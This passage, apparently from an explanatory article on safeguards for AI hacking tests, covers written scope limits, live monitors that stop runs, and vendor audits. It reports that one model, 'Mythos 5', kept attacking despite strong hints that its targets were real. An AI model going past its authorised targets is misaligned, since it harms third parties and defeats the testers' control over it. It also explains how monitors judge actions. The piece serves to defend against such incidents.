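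Written limits are much easier to set. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling the model it has no access. If the model is told it has no access and this is false, it has a reason to treat real websites as simulated, whereas the instruction still applies. A criminal wouldn't set such limits, but testers can forbid some targets without restricting the methods a model may use on the others. Written limits work only if the model obeys them. Hints about authorisation made a large difference to Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 continued despite much stronger hints that its targets were real.

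Live monitoring can help in some cases where a model disobeys instructions. AISI is introducing it, and Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the run and alerts a person. But a hacking test consists largely of suspicious actions. If a monitor had wrongly stopped 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, staff would have had to search through about 1,410 false alarms to find six real incidents, and would have lost the results of the wrongly stopped runs. A monitor that checks which addresses the model contacts should raise fewer false alarms than one that judges the model's intentions, and the model can't persuade it to allow an action.

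Auditing vendors may be the most awkward precaution. Developers have good reason to inspect the networks where their unguarded models run, but a vendor may not want one customer's staff looking at challenges it also sells to that customer's rivals. Inspections also give a developer more power over people who are supposed to judge its models independently. If the requirements are expensive, small testing firms will drop out, leaving developers even more dependent on the few that remain. A shared standard and an inspector who works for none of the developers would reduce all three problems, but both would need funding.

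Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Semafor that following every best practice may no longer be enough and that testers probably need new ones. Irregular says that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may not remain true as models improve.

An engagement like the bank's needs far less. Its testers used a Daybreak model only to read code, which requires a connection only to the model's supplier. If they wanted the model to attack the refund service too, the bank could ask for a list of the addresses the model may contact, a firewall that enforces the list, and a named person who can stop the run at any hour. The firm could arrange most of that on the day it sets aside for setup.
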